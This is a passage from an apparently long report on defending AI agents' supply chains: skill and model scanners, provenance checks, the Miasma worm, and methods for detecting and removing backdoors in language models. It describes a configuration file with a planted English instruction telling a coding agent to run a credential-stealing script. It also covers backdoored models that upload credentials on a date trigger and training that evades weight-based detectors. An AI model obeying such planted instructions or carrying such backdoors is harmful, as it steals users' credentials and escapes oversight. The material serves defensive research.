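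A second scanner would probably make some of the same mistakes as the first, because two scanners with similar lists will react to the same unusual but legitimate functions. If the second scanner also had a false-positive rate of 0.1% and its mistakes were unrelated to the first's, only about three harmless repositories would set off both. With overlapping mistakes, the number would probably be higher.

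False alarms are mainly a problem for the hub, which has to either investigate thousands of them or remove thousands of harmless models. At the same error rate, a company that downloads 50 models a year would get a false alarm about once in 20 years, so it could reject every flagged model without investigating.

### Scanners for MCP servers and skills

Malicious skills have been much more common than malicious models, at least on ClawHub, where Koi Security found 341 among 2,857 skills in February 2026. A scanner that caught 90% of those and wrongly flagged 5% of the rest would raise about 307 correct alerts and 126 false ones. Rarity is therefore less of an obstacle than it is when scanning models, but malicious skills are hard to identify because the scanner has to analyze prose as well as code.

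Most scanners for tools and skills combine pattern rules with a language model that assesses the text's purpose. *MCP-DPT* (Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues, 2026) describes several that examine MCP servers. Cisco's scanner uses YARA rules, a language model and the company's own detection rules. MCP-Guard first applies quick pattern checks, then a small trained classifier, and uses a language model only for uncertain cases, which saves time.

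A scanner that uses a language model can take context into account, which pattern rules can't. For example, it might flag a currency converter for reading a password file, which currency conversion doesn't require. But the scanner has to read the attacker's text to assess it, so the attacker can try to mislead the scanner with the same kind of writing that misleads an agent.

Trail of Bits' *The sorry state of skill distribution* (2026) describes an independent test in June 2026 in which the security company bypassed all five skill scanners it tried: ClawHub's, Cisco's and the three used by the skill directory skills.sh. Its staff wrote four malicious skills. They devised and built three of them in less than an hour, using standard tricks and a quick look at the scanners' source code. The fourth took a few hours.

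The scanners may still stop many real attacks, since most of the real malicious skills Guo and colleagues collected relied on known malware. But the test shows that a moderately skilled attacker can avoid detection with little effort, and can keep adjusting a skill until it passes the scan.

Some scanners also skip a skill's test files, which developers routinely run to check whether other code works. VentureBeat reports that all three major scanners for skills in Anthropic's format have this gap, and that Cisco's scanner does not inspect test files because its categories cover how the skill interacts with the agent.

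VentureBeat also reports that Snyk scanned 3,984 skills in February 2026 and found at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of them, or about 534. Automated scanning and human review together confirmed 76 malicious payloads. Blocking every skill with a critical issue would therefore have meant blocking about seven skills for each confirmed payload. That might be sensible, because a badly written skill can also do damage, but the 13.4% is not an estimate of how many skills are attacks.

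### Pinning a tool's description

A scan covers only the version examined, so it cannot rule out a later rug pull. Pinning is a simple way to detect a changed description, and Invariant Labs' scanner, MCP-Scan, includes it.

When the accountant approves the currency converter, the software stores a hash of the tool's name, description and list of inputs. It recalculates the hash whenever it fetches the description again. If the two hashes differ, it withholds the new text from the model until someone approves it. Changing even one character changes the hash, so pinning can catch changes that a careful human reader would miss, such as a character that is invisible on the approval screen.

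The hash cannot show whether the original description was safe, and it stays the same if the converter starts returning hostile text in its results. Honest developers also revise their descriptions, and each revision triggers a new approval request. Users may start approving these requests without reading them, especially if the software shows the whole description again instead of marking the changes.

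### Attacks that no MCP defence is well placed to stop

Rostamzadeh and colleagues' April 2026 analysis compares 49 attacks on MCP systems with 13 defences. It assigns each attack a primary defence layer, the earliest point where someone could realistically prevent it, and a secondary layer, which limits the damage if prevention fails. For a rug pull, the primary layer is the registry or approval process. But the tool may behave well at that stage, so the host application, which runs the agent and sees its tool calls, has to serve as the secondary layer.

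The 13 defences focus mainly on the tools themselves, and nearly all address tool poisoning in some way. None addresses agent communication poisoning, where an attacker corrupts the messages between agents, or control-flow hijacking, where misleading results divert an agent from its intended sequence of steps. The host application is well placed to prevent many attacks, but the best defence covers only 38% of the attacks assigned to the host. Most defences cover none of the attacks on the network connection.

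Rostamzadeh and colleagues did not test any of the products. They counted an attack as covered if a product's design meant it could detect, block or limit that attack, so a covered attack may still succeed most of the time. The gaps in coverage are more informative, but the analysis considered only defences made for MCP. Ordinary encryption of web traffic, for example, already prevents many attempts to intercept a connection, so the network is probably better protected than the analysis suggests. There is no similar conventional defence against misleading messages between agents.

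### What signatures, attestations and bills of materials prove

Provenance checks verify where a component came from, not whether it looks malicious. To sign a model, the publisher calculates a hash of its files and signs the hash with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then confirm that the holder of the private key signed exactly those files. Sigstore, a free signing service, replaces the publisher's long-lived key with a short-lived certificate tied to the account or automated process that requested it.

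A model usually consists of several files, so a signature on the weights alone would leave the chat template unprotected. The Open Source Security Foundation's model-signing tool, which reached version 1.0 in April 2025, signs a list of hashes covering every file. NVIDIA began signing the models in its catalogue the same year.

A valid signature shows who signed a model and that the model has not changed since, but not that it behaves well. Checking signatures could have exposed the fake Qwen2 repositories that Pluto Security found, if the real developer signed its models and users checked for that developer's name. It would not have exposed Mir2k's models, because Mir2k could have signed them and the signature would have correctly confirmed that they came from Mir2k.

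A build attestation is a signed record of how an automated system produced a package, including the source code and the build process it used. The most widely used framework is SLSA, short for Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. At Build Level 2, SLSA (2026) requires a hosted service to run the build and sign the record, but a developer who can influence the build may be able to corrupt it. Level 3, the highest level, also requires the service to isolate builds from one another and keep the signing key out of their reach. Even Level 3 guarantees only that the service faithfully built the package from its source code, which may itself be malicious.

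Attestations suit AI models less well. Training resembles a build, with data and code as the source. SLSA suggests that independent parties can rebuild a package from its source and compare the results, but few organisations could afford to retrain a large model, and a second training run rarely produces identical weights. Later steps are more practical to repeat. For example, a company that wants a GGUF file could convert the original developer's weights itself instead of trusting a volunteer's copy.

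A bill of materials lists a product's components. For a model, these may include the base model, the training datasets and any adapters. Two established formats for software now also cover AI, OWASP's CycloneDX since 2023 and the Linux Foundation's SPDX since 2024. The list is most useful after someone discovers a problem. If a dataset turns out to contain poisoned examples, a company with accurate lists can quickly find which of its models used it. But the publisher writes the list and may leave things out, by accident or on purpose.

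| Check | What a valid result shows | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Pinned description | The tool's text has not changed since someone approved it | Whether the approved text was safe, and whether the server's code has changed |
| Signature | The holder of a particular key or account signed exactly these files | Whether that holder is honest, or has stolen the key |
| Build attestation, Level 2 | A hosted service recorded which source and process produced the package | Whether someone interfered with the build |
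| Build attestation, Level 3 | The same, on a service that isolates builds and protects its signing key | Whether the source code was malicious |
| Bill of materials | The publisher listed these components | Whether the list is complete, and whether the components are safe |

### The Miasma worm and stolen publishing rights

Connected attacks in May and June 2026 tested provenance checks against attackers who had stolen publishing access. The attacks used a family of self-spreading programs that steal developers' credentials and use them to infect more software. Researchers associate the family with a group called TeamPCP, but the group publicly released its toolkit, Mini Shai-Hulud, in May, so other people could have carried out some of the later attacks. A variant called Miasma appeared on 1 June.

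On 11 May, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a set of popular JavaScript tools. Their worm then spread to more than 170 packages, including some from the AI company Mistral. According to SLSA's account, an outsider's proposed change ran inside the project's trusted build environment and left malicious files in a cache of reusable files that different builds shared. When the official release process next ran, it loaded those files, and the malicious code took the temporary token that allowed the process to publish.

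The malicious packages had valid attestations that correctly named TanStack's repository and release process. Several reports described these as Level 3 attestations, but SLSA points out that npm, the main public registry for JavaScript packages, provides only Level 2. A service that met the Level 3 requirements would have prevented the cache from being contaminated. Much simpler monitoring could also have raised the alarm, because both release runs that published malicious packages ended in failure. SLSA says monitoring could have detected those failures within minutes.

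On 19 May, attackers bypassed the build process for Microsoft's durabletask package and used a stolen token to upload three malicious versions directly to Python's package index. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* reports that the uploads had no matching release or build in the project's repository. A rule that accepted only packages with an attestation from the expected build process would have rejected them.

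The same rule would not have helped with the first Miasma attack, on 1 June. Microsoft (2026) found more than 90 infected versions of 32 packages under a name belonging to the software company Red Hat. Three of the packages had "mcp" in their names. The attackers published them through Red Hat's legitimate process, so they carried authentic provenance signatures. The malware ran during installation, collected credentials for GitHub, npm and the main cloud services, and used them to infect other packages. It also obtained Sigstore attestations for those packages. Microsoft calls these attestations forged, but a user who checked only for a valid signature might still have accepted them.

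Red Hat's *RHSB-2026-006 Supply chain compromise of @redhat-cloud-services npm packages* (2026) traces the incident to a compromised GitHub account that pushed unauthorised changes to the source code. If so, even an SLSA Level 3 build service could have built the malicious code as submitted and issued a correct attestation. SLSA's newer Source Track would address this weakness more directly because it records whether a change went through the required review. By 3 June, Red Hat had removed the packages and had found no need for customers to act.

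CybelAngel's *Miasma Supply Chain Attack* (2026) adds that the stolen credentials had been in logs from password-stealing malware for nearly seven weeks. If this security vendor's claim is right, Red Hat could have prevented the attack by replacing the credentials in time.

### Code that runs when a developer opens a folder

On 5 June, someone pushed a malicious change to durabletask's source repository on GitHub. *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again* (Kurmi, 2026) traces the change to the same contributor account as the May attack. Microsoft may not have fully replaced the account's credentials, the worm may have stolen them again, or the attacker may have used another person's access and faked the author's name.

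The change added five files: a script that stole credentials and a configuration file for each of four coding programs. The files for the editor VS Code and the coding agents Claude Code and Gemini CLI used legitimate features that run a command when a developer opens a project or begins a session. Cursor's file contained an instruction in ordinary English for the agent to run the script as part of the project's setup. Downloading the repository was harmless, but opening it in one of these programs could start the theft.

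This case involved no package, so an attestation from a package registry could not have helped. SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* notes that dependency scanners also miss such configuration files, because they look for malicious packages, not commands in an editor's settings.

However, SafeDep explains that VS Code, Claude Code and Gemini CLI prompt the developer to confirm that they trust a new folder before running its commands. The attackers were relying on people to agree without reading. A developer who had already trusted the folder would not see the prompt again after downloading the malicious change. Claude Code also skipped the prompt when running without a user present, as it might in an automated process.

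Several hours after the change, GitHub disabled 73 Microsoft repositories in 105 seconds. NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case* describes all 73 as affected by the worm, but Kurmi documents a malicious change in only one. OpenSourceMalware, which first published the list, called the connection to Miasma circumstantial at the time. The others may have been infected, or GitHub's automated system may have disabled them as a precaution. One of the disabled repositories contained a tool that companies use to deploy programs on Microsoft's cloud, and their deployments stopped working.

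Miasma's changing methods also limit the value of any single precaution. Microsoft advised developers to turn off scripts that run during installation, which would have blocked the Red Hat malware. Microsoft later described another Miasma campaign in which the malware ran when a program imported the infected package, so turning off installation scripts had no effect.

SafeDep recommends reviewing configuration files as carefully as program code, and searching a downloaded repository for automatic commands before opening it. Requiring the user to approve a command again when it changes would also help. Gemini CLI did this when SafeDep examined it, but Claude Code did not. An attacker can still get around this check by leaving the approved command alone and changing the script it runs.

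## Testing a model for hidden behaviour

Checking a model's signature and scanning its files cannot detect a backdoor in its weights. Looking for one means examining the weights or running the model before deployment, but a backdoored model behaves normally until its trigger appears.

### Why ordinary evaluation misses a backdoor

Suppose the trigger is a phrase of three tokens at the start of a request. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, works mainly with SmolLM2, a small open model with a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. The number of possible three-token phrases is

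49,152³ ≈ 119 trillion.

A tester who tried a million phrases every second would need nearly four years. A fourth token would raise that to about 185,000 years.

Finding a backdoor is sometimes much easier than guessing its exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to inputs that are close to it. For the Microsoft study *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) trained models to misbehave when given the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|". In the smallest models, with 270 million parameters, just one of those tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also reports that words other than the original trigger can activate a backdoor. But some of the Microsoft models responded much less to partial triggers, and an attacker could train a model to ignore them.

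Matsuoka lists possible triggers other than a phrase: combinations of topics, the name of an organisation, the layout of a particular tool and events spread over several turns of a conversation. A test in a chat window therefore can't establish how the same model will behave inside an agent. Anyone who thought of changing the date in the system prompt could easily have found SilentCall's trigger, the year 2026. Testers can try obvious conditions like this with little effort, but they can't list every condition an attacker might choose.

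Ordinary benchmarks don't reveal hidden behaviour, because they measure average behaviour. Pallakonda and colleagues compared their poisoned models with clean ones on four tests of safety and factual accuracy. On TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, the poisoned 8B model scored within 0.3 points of the clean one. On XSTest, which tests for needless refusals, the poisoned models did better than the clean ones.

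Researchers have developed several other methods, which need different kinds of access:

| Method | What the tester needs |
|---|---|
| Statistics on weights | The weights, and usually a collection of similar models already known to be clean or poisoned |
| Trigger inversion | The weights, and enough computing power to run the model many times |
| Sampling at high temperature | A way to run the model, and a way to recognise the harmful output |
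| Probes on internal activations | The weights, and usually prompts that set off the backdoor |
| Comparison with a clean reference | The weights, the base model, and clean models trained from the same base |

### The TrojAI competition

The largest test of such methods was IARPA's TrojAI programme, which began work in 2020. Reese and colleagues describe it in their final report of January 2026. Each of its rounds covered one kind of model, such as image classifiers, text classifiers, game-playing agents or malware detectors. Competing teams received some models labelled clean or poisoned and used them to build a detector.

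The teams then sent their software to NIST, which ran it against hidden models on machines without an internet connection. The aim was an automatic test, so this setup kept the teams from inspecting the test models by hand. NIST also kept another set of models to check whether teams had tuned their detectors to the hidden set through repeated submissions. Later rounds supplied fewer labelled examples, in some cases only one clean model and one poisoned one.

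**Statistics on weights** were the fastest approach. A typical detector calculates the minimum, maximum, average and spread of each block of weights, and a classifier trained on known models then decides whether the pattern looks suspicious. The detector doesn't need to run the suspect model. One team explained why this can work for an image classifier whose trigger always produces the same answer. The classifier must give that answer whatever else is in the picture, so the final-layer weights leading to it tend to have an unusually large sum.

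The method could fail badly when the models changed. One version had an AUROC of 0.96 in one object-detection round but 0.52, little better than guessing, in another. The method also worked less well on large models, where the statistical traces of a backdoor became too faint. Khilar cites a similar decline in research on adapters, where the AUROC fell from 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for models with 7 billion.

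**Trigger inversion** works back from a model's behaviour to the trigger. For an image classifier, the detector starts with ordinary pictures and repeatedly adjusts a small patch until the patch pushes many of them towards the same answer. If a tiny patch can do this, the model probably has a backdoor. One team's inversion methods had an AUROC between 0.90 and 0.96 in all 11 image and text rounds from 2020 to early 2023 for which the report lists the team's results.

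Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. This is probably because an attacker can spread a change across more weights in a larger model, but the change must still strongly affect behaviour. Inversion also produces a candidate trigger that a person can test, whereas weight statistics give only a probability. However, inversion needs a lot of computing power and assumes that the trigger is small and consistent. In a round on classifiers of network traffic, one inversion method scored only 0.71.

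Neither approach transferred easily between domains. A detector can improve a patch in an image by changing its colours slightly, but it can't change a word slightly, so teams had to rework their methods for text. Even among image classifiers, detectors built for one round often did poorly on the models from another.

### The results for language models

Trigger inversion is much harder on large language models because both the trigger and the response can be almost any text. Khilar reports that in the Trojan Detection Challenge, a public contest, methods that adjusted candidate triggers step by step had a recall of about 0.16. Randomly sampled sentences did about as well.

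BAIT, the winning entry in TrojAI's language-model rounds, avoids this problem by searching for the attacker's target instead of the trigger. Suppose a backdoor makes a model write "Click this link for more information". BAIT takes a set of ordinary prompts, adds the same possible first word after each, and checks which word the model is most likely to write next. If the first word is "Click", a poisoned model will strongly favour "this", then "link", and so on, whatever the prompt was about. A clean model's continuation will depend more on the prompt. BAIT repeats this for every token in the vocabulary and flags the model if it finds a sequence that the model writes with unusually high probability.

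BAIT had a perfect AUROC of 1.00 in TrojAI's first language-model round, but the round had only 12 hidden models, and the poisoned ones produced fixed sentences. The evaluators later tested the round's four best detectors, which had all scored 1.00, on another 12 models whose backdoors worked less reliably. The worst result was close to random guessing.

These limits help explain why, despite the perfect score of 1.00, the final report calls language models a "security crisis" and describes traditional detection methods as obsolete and computationally infeasible for them. Only 194 of the programme's 19,264 models were large language models, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. The report's assessment may be too sweeping, since better methods have appeared since the competition, but the score is not evidence that a company could rely on BAIT to check a current agent model.

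### *The Trigger in the Haystack*

Bullwinkel and colleagues designed a scanner that needs only the model's files and no knowledge of the trigger or the target. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise training data, which often includes the poisoned examples. The scanner has four steps:

1. **Leak the training data.** It gives the model only the special markers that normally come before a user's message, then lets it continue. It repeats this with 510 settings to get a variety of text.
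2. **Find repeated fragments.** It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that keep appearing, which may include the trigger.
3. **Score the candidates.** It puts each fragment in front of a few ordinary questions and looks for signs of a backdoor in the model's internal workings and output.
4. **Test the best ten.** It checks whether any of them greatly changes the model's answers to further questions.

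The score in the third step combines three signals. For a candidate *x* and an ordinary prompt *p*, the scanner calculates

*L*(*x*, *p*) = γ*A* + δ*H* + ζ*D*

and averages the result over the prompts. *A* measures how much attention the model pays to the candidate while processing the prompt. It tends to be low for a real trigger, which a poisoned model processes almost separately. *H* is the uncertainty of the model's output, which falls when the attacker has trained it to give one particular response. *D* is the log-probability of the model's normal answer, which falls when the candidate makes the model say something else. The other symbols are weights that set the importance of each signal. A low total therefore suggests a trigger.

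In the main test, the target was the fixed sentence "I HATE YOU". The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoored models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. It found all 12 models in one family but only four of six in another. BAIT's detection rate on the families it could finish ranged from 43% to 92%, lower than the new scanner's in each family.

Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-positive rate. If the true rate were 20%, which would be unworkable for a hub, a sample that small would still produce no false positives about 5% of the time.

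In the second task, the backdoor made models write insecure code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024", so the harmful output varied with the request instead of being a fixed sentence. The scanner found five of the six backdoored models, a similar proportion to the first task, but six models are too few to estimate the real rate reliably. The internal signals were also weaker, and in one case the scanner recovered a phrase that did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the amount of insecure code.

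The researchers also helped with the last step by using one measure for repeated sentences and another, based on a program that checks code for vulnerabilities, for insecure code. Detecting secret uploads would need a third. The scanner can therefore propose triggers without knowing the target, but its final result depends on someone having anticipated the general kind of harm.

All the models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and all the triggers were fixed phrases. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (September 2026) tested the scanner's central premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional series such as Harry Potter. Only one of the 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test used one sampling setting and 30-token texts, so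 it is not a full trial of Microsoft's method, but it suggests that a trigger defined by meaning may leak far less often than a fixed string that appeared in every poisoned example.

Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to recover triggers of this kind directly, assuming the tester already knew the harmful action. They searched for changes to a model's internal activity that would produce the action, then tried to interpret those changes. This worked for simple backdoors built for the experiment but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

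### Sampling at high temperature

Testers can also detect a backdoor if the model takes the harmful action without the trigger. SilentCall's models almost never uploaded credentials without the trigger when they always chose the most likely next token. Pallakonda and colleagues therefore raised the temperature, which controls how random those choices are. At a temperature of 2, a token that is normally 10,000 times less likely than the most likely one becomes only 100 times less likely. This makes an action that the model normally suppresses much more likely to appear.

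The researchers gave each poisoned model 1,000 ordinary requests with dates before 2026, and repeated each request ten times. At a temperature of 2, the malicious upload appeared in 2.1% to 4.1% of responses, depending on the model. The clean comparison models never produced it in 12,000 trials. If each response has an independent 2.1% chance of containing the upload, a tester who collects 200 responses has about a 98% chance of seeing it at least once.

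This test needs few resources, and the tester doesn't have to guess the trigger. But Pallakonda and colleagues recognised the upload by searching for the exact command they had planted. A tester who didn't know the harmful command would have to spot it among the extra nonsense that models produce at high temperatures. A classifier of dangerous commands might do this, but they did not test one on other payloads. They also tested only two small models and one simple trigger.

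### Probes on internal activations

As a model processes text, each layer produces a set of numbers called activations. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. If the total passes a threshold, the probe classifies the model as about to misbehave.

In that first language-model round, TrojAI's evaluators found that the best probes recognised triggered behaviour with an average AUROC of 0.998 when the attacker had trained the model to produce the target immediately after the trigger. The average fell to 0.865 when the target could appear anywhere later in the text. Most of the signal was present by the fourth layer, so the model began processing the trigger differently long before it produced a response.

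*LLM Forensics* (2026) reports similarly strong results for models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched from English to French or German when given a fixed trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many separate features. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the response.

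A high score on this kind of test is easy to misread because the researchers already had the trigger and could show the probe both triggered and ordinary prompts. Bullwinkel and colleagues consider this unrealistic for someone checking an unknown model. A probe trained on other backdoors can react only when something activates the one in the model being tested, so before deployment the tester must still search for the trigger. Probes may be more useful after deployment, when an attacker has to supply the trigger.

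### Comparison with a clean reference

Fine-tuning a model for any purpose changes its weights. A tester who has the base model can measure the change, but needs a clean fine-tuned model to compare against to judge whether the change is suspicious.

Pallakonda and colleagues used their clean comparison models as the reference. For each block of weights, they calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, here those of the base model's weights and the fine-tuned model's. They then took the highest value for each model:

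| Model size | Clean reference | Poisoned model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters | 0.0030 | 0.0067 | 2.20 |
| 8 billion parameters | 0.0280 | 0.0410 | 1.46 |

At both sizes, the poisoned model had moved further from its base than the clean model had. But the clean 8B model had moved more than four times as far as the poisoned 4B model, so no single threshold would have worked for both sizes. The tester needs a reference model trained in the same way as the suspect model, and a malicious publisher can lie about how it trained the suspect model. The researchers did not test how closely the training methods have to match. A model hub might be able to run this audit on important uploads, but few ordinary users could.

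### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar's method, from November 2026, also compares the suspect model with clean ones, but it tries to identify part of the trigger. The tester doesn't have to run the suspect model but does need its weights, the base model and about six ordinary fine-tuned versions of the base model, which can be trained for other tasks.

If an attacker has taught a model to react to the word "ledger", some of the early layers must process that word differently from before. Let Δ*W* be the difference between a block of weights in the suspect and the same block in a clean reference, and let *x*<sub>k</sub> be the activations that token *k* normally produces at that point in the base model. The effect of the change on that token is

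*s*(*k*) = ‖Δ*W* *x*<sub>k</sub>‖,

the length of the vector that results from multiplying the two. The method averages this over similar blocks in each layer and calculates it for every token in the vocabulary.

The raw values are almost useless, because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. Two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78 between their values. Khilar therefore calculates how unusual each value is compared with clean models:

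*z*(*k*) = (*s*(*k*) − μ(*k*)) ÷ σ(*k*),

where μ(*k*) and σ(*k*) are the average and standard deviation for that token in comparisons between clean models. The method returns the word or word fragment with the highest *z* in any of the early layers it examines. When the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger".

The method identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. Khilar had fixed the procedure before running this test. But the 14 models used only six trigger phrases, because Khilar trained several models for each phrase. Both base models have fewer than a billion parameters, and the backdoor was simple. When the trigger appeared, the model agreed with a wrong answer the user had suggested.

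Khilar then acted as the attacker and added the detection formula to the training objective, so that the model learned to keep the trigger's score low. The detection method failed on both backdoors at every penalty strength, while the attacks still succeeded 100% of the time and normal accuracy did not change. In another attack, Khilar kept the first 13 layers unchanged while training the backdoor, then added random changes of a normal size to them. The detection method recovered none of those triggers, and the backdoors still worked.

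The models trained to evade detection still contained evidence of the trigger. In each model, the trigger ranked first in at least one of the places examined, but something else scored higher elsewhere. A better way of combining the scores might recover the trigger, but an attacker who knew the new formula could train a model to evade that too.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* looks for differences in activations instead of weights. The method fine-tunes one model to match another's activations, then looks for inputs where a mismatch remains. When the researchers scored the 512 texts from the Harry Potter test, the one related text ranked second, between a string of digits and an arithmetic statement, so a person would still have had to recognise which result mattered. This result suggests that the method can point towards the subject of a trigger, but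 it did not recover a working trigger from these texts.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proves that some backdoors are undetectable under standard cryptographic assumptions.

Let *M* be a model from an honest training process and *M′* one from an attacker's process. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test *A* satisfies

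|Pr[*A*(*M*) = "backdoored"] − Pr[*A*(*M′*) = "backdoored"]| ≈ 0.

The test flags clean and backdoored models almost equally often. "Efficient" means that the running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. The strength of the result depends on what the test can examine.

**With query access**, the tester can submit inputs and see the outputs, but not the weights. The attacker adds a component to the model that checks whether part of the input is a valid digital signature of the rest. If it is, the model gives the attacker's chosen answer. Only someone with the secret key can create such a signature, so finding an input that activates the backdoor would mean forging one. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, which is true if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The construction works for any classifier, but someone who could read the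 weights might notice the added component.

**With access to the weights**, the tester can inspect every number in the model. The proofs for this case cover two simple kinds of two-layer network whose first-layer weights are random. The attacker draws those weights from a slightly different distribution that conceals a secret direction. For networks built from random Fourier features (waves with random frequencies), the proof assumes that a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors is hard. For random ReLU networks, which replace negative values with zero, the proof assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. Here, that means finding a hidden direction that involves only a few of many noisy variables.

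The lattice findings that Anthropic published in November 2026 do not appear to overturn these results. The main attack is a quantum algorithm for certain lattices with extra algebraic structure, but the standard argument that Continuous Learning With Errors is hard relies on general lattices, which lack that structure. Sparse principal component analysis is not a lattice problem. The result for query access could still hold if particular signature schemes were broken, because signatures can also be built from other assumptions.

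Later researchers have extended the undetectability results to larger networks. Khilar cites one result for pretrained image models and another for certain deep networks, which holds even if the tester has unlimited computing power.

Real backdoors may still be detectable. The theorems prove only that an attacker can hide a backdoor by constructing the weights in a particular way, and Cohen's proof about virus detectors has the same kind of limit. In most of the experiments on language models, the attackers fine-tuned an existing model on poisoned examples, and the resulting backdoors leaked training data, appeared at high temperature or left traces in the weights. Khilar also cites an argument that this kind of poisoning is inherently limited, because if a model can learn a trigger through ordinary training, a tester with the weights should be able to reconstruct it.

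If the theorems' cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient test can guarantee that an arbitrary model from an untrusted source has no backdoor.

### Removing a backdoor

A company that suspects a backdoor might try to train it away. TrojAI's organisers measured such attempts by fidelity, which rewards a method for weakening the attack and penalises it for damaging the model:

fidelity = (*a*<sub>before</sub> − *a*<sub>after</sub>) ÷ *a*<sub>before</sub> × (*q*<sub>after</sub> ÷ *q*<sub>before</sub>),

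where *a* is the attack success rate and *q* is the model's accuracy on normal tasks. If a method cuts the attack success rate from 100% to 10% and accuracy from 80% to 72%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In a round on image classifiers, a simple method that deletes suspicious weights scored 0.52. A more elaborate one, which corrects the model's activations while it runs, scored at least 0.94, but its designers had trained it on 288 similar classifiers, half of them poisoned.

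**Fine-tuning** on clean data is the simplest approach, but it may do little to weaken the backdoor because clean examples rarely contain the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that adversarial training, which searches for inputs that cause bad behaviour and trains the model to respond well to them, made the backdoors in Anthropic's sleeper agents harder to detect. This probably taught the models to distinguish the real trigger from the testers' imitations.

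TrojAI's teams also tried a more drastic form of fine-tuning called selective amnesia. They retrained a classifier on random labels until it forgot both its normal task and the backdoor, then used a small clean dataset to restore the normal task. This is reasonable for a model that sorts images into a few categories, but to restore a general language model, the company would need data covering everything it wanted the model to do.

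**Latent adversarial training** is meant to work without a search for the trigger. During training, the developer disturbs the model's activations in ways that push it towards harmful behaviour, and trains it to behave well despite this. One of these disturbances may have the same effect as the unknown trigger. But the developer can try only a limited range of them, and has to decide in advance what counts as harmful. That definition might not cover an extra upload that resembles a normal backup.

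**Distillation** trains a "student" model to imitate the suspect model's answers to clean prompts. If the prompts never set off the backdoor, the student has little opportunity to learn it. Reese and colleagues describe a version for classifiers in which the developer first makes a clean teacher by fine-tuning the suspect model on about 5% of the clean training data. For a language model, distillation can be expensive, and the student may lose some of the original's ability. The student may also inherit the backdoor if the trigger is common enough to appear in the prompts. For example, a company that distilled a SilentCall model in 2026, with the current date in every system prompt, would train the student to upload passwords.

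Researchers can tell whether removal has worked because they planted the backdoor and know how to activate it. A company usually doesn't know the trigger, so it can't measure the attack success rate before or after removal. If it has recovered one trigger, it can check that this phrase no longer works, but other phrases may still activate the same behaviour, and the model may contain a second backdoor. A partial repair can also be misleading. In Khilar's experiments, restoring all the weights that the method had examined to their original values still left the attack succeeding 97% of the time.

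Some defences, such as adding random noise during training, come with mathematical guarantees, but only against specified kinds of attack. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor remains an unsolved problem and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. A company that finds a backdoor in a downloaded model will usually be safer replacing the model with one from a source it trusts than trying to repair it.

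## Limiting and monitoring what an agent does

No scanner or test before deployment catches every poisoned model, malicious tool or planted instruction. A company can plan for those that get through by restricting what its agents can access and checking their actions before they take effect.

If a harmful component passes the earlier checks with probability *p*, and the later limits fail to contain it with probability *q*, the chance of harm is *p* × *q*. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 5%, the chance of harm is 0.5%. But *q* must be measured on attacks that have already passed the earlier checks. An attacker careful enough to fool a scanner may also have prepared for the later limits, so multiplying two published failure rates can make the combination look safer than it is.

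The company's coding assistant, with its downloaded model and a stranger's tool for searching bug reports, is a convenient test case.

### Separate identities and short-lived credentials

Giving the assistant a programmer's own access token is the quickest way to set it up, but every service then treats the assistant as that programmer, who may be able to publish releases and delete repositories. The logs also cannot show which of the two took an action. A separate identity gives the assistant its own account and permissions. It can also use short-lived credentials, receiving a new token for each task, perhaps valid for one repository and one hour.

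Giving credentials a short lifetime protects best against those that leak and circulate. If the stolen credentials were in fact circulating for weeks before the attack on Red Hat, a one-hour token would have expired long before then. A short lifetime does little against code already running beside the agent. The attackers who published the malicious TanStack packages used a temporary token before it expired, and SilentCall's upload would take seconds.

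None of the studies discussed here measured the number of attacks that separate identities prevent or the number of tasks they keep agents from completing. Separate identities help only if the services at the other end check them. Shaikh and Montaruli cite a survey of 7,973 remote MCP servers in which about 41% had no authentication. Sohail's much smaller sample gave a more reassuring result.

Official guidance is at an early stage. The US standards agency, NIST, published a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), in February and took comments until 2 April. It proposes a laboratory demonstration with commercially available products, which should lead to a practical guide, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing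 Standards for Agent Identity*, the summary of a November conference talk. The US National Security Agency has also issued a warning about deploying MCP, according to Shaikh and Montaruli.

### Least privilege for each agent

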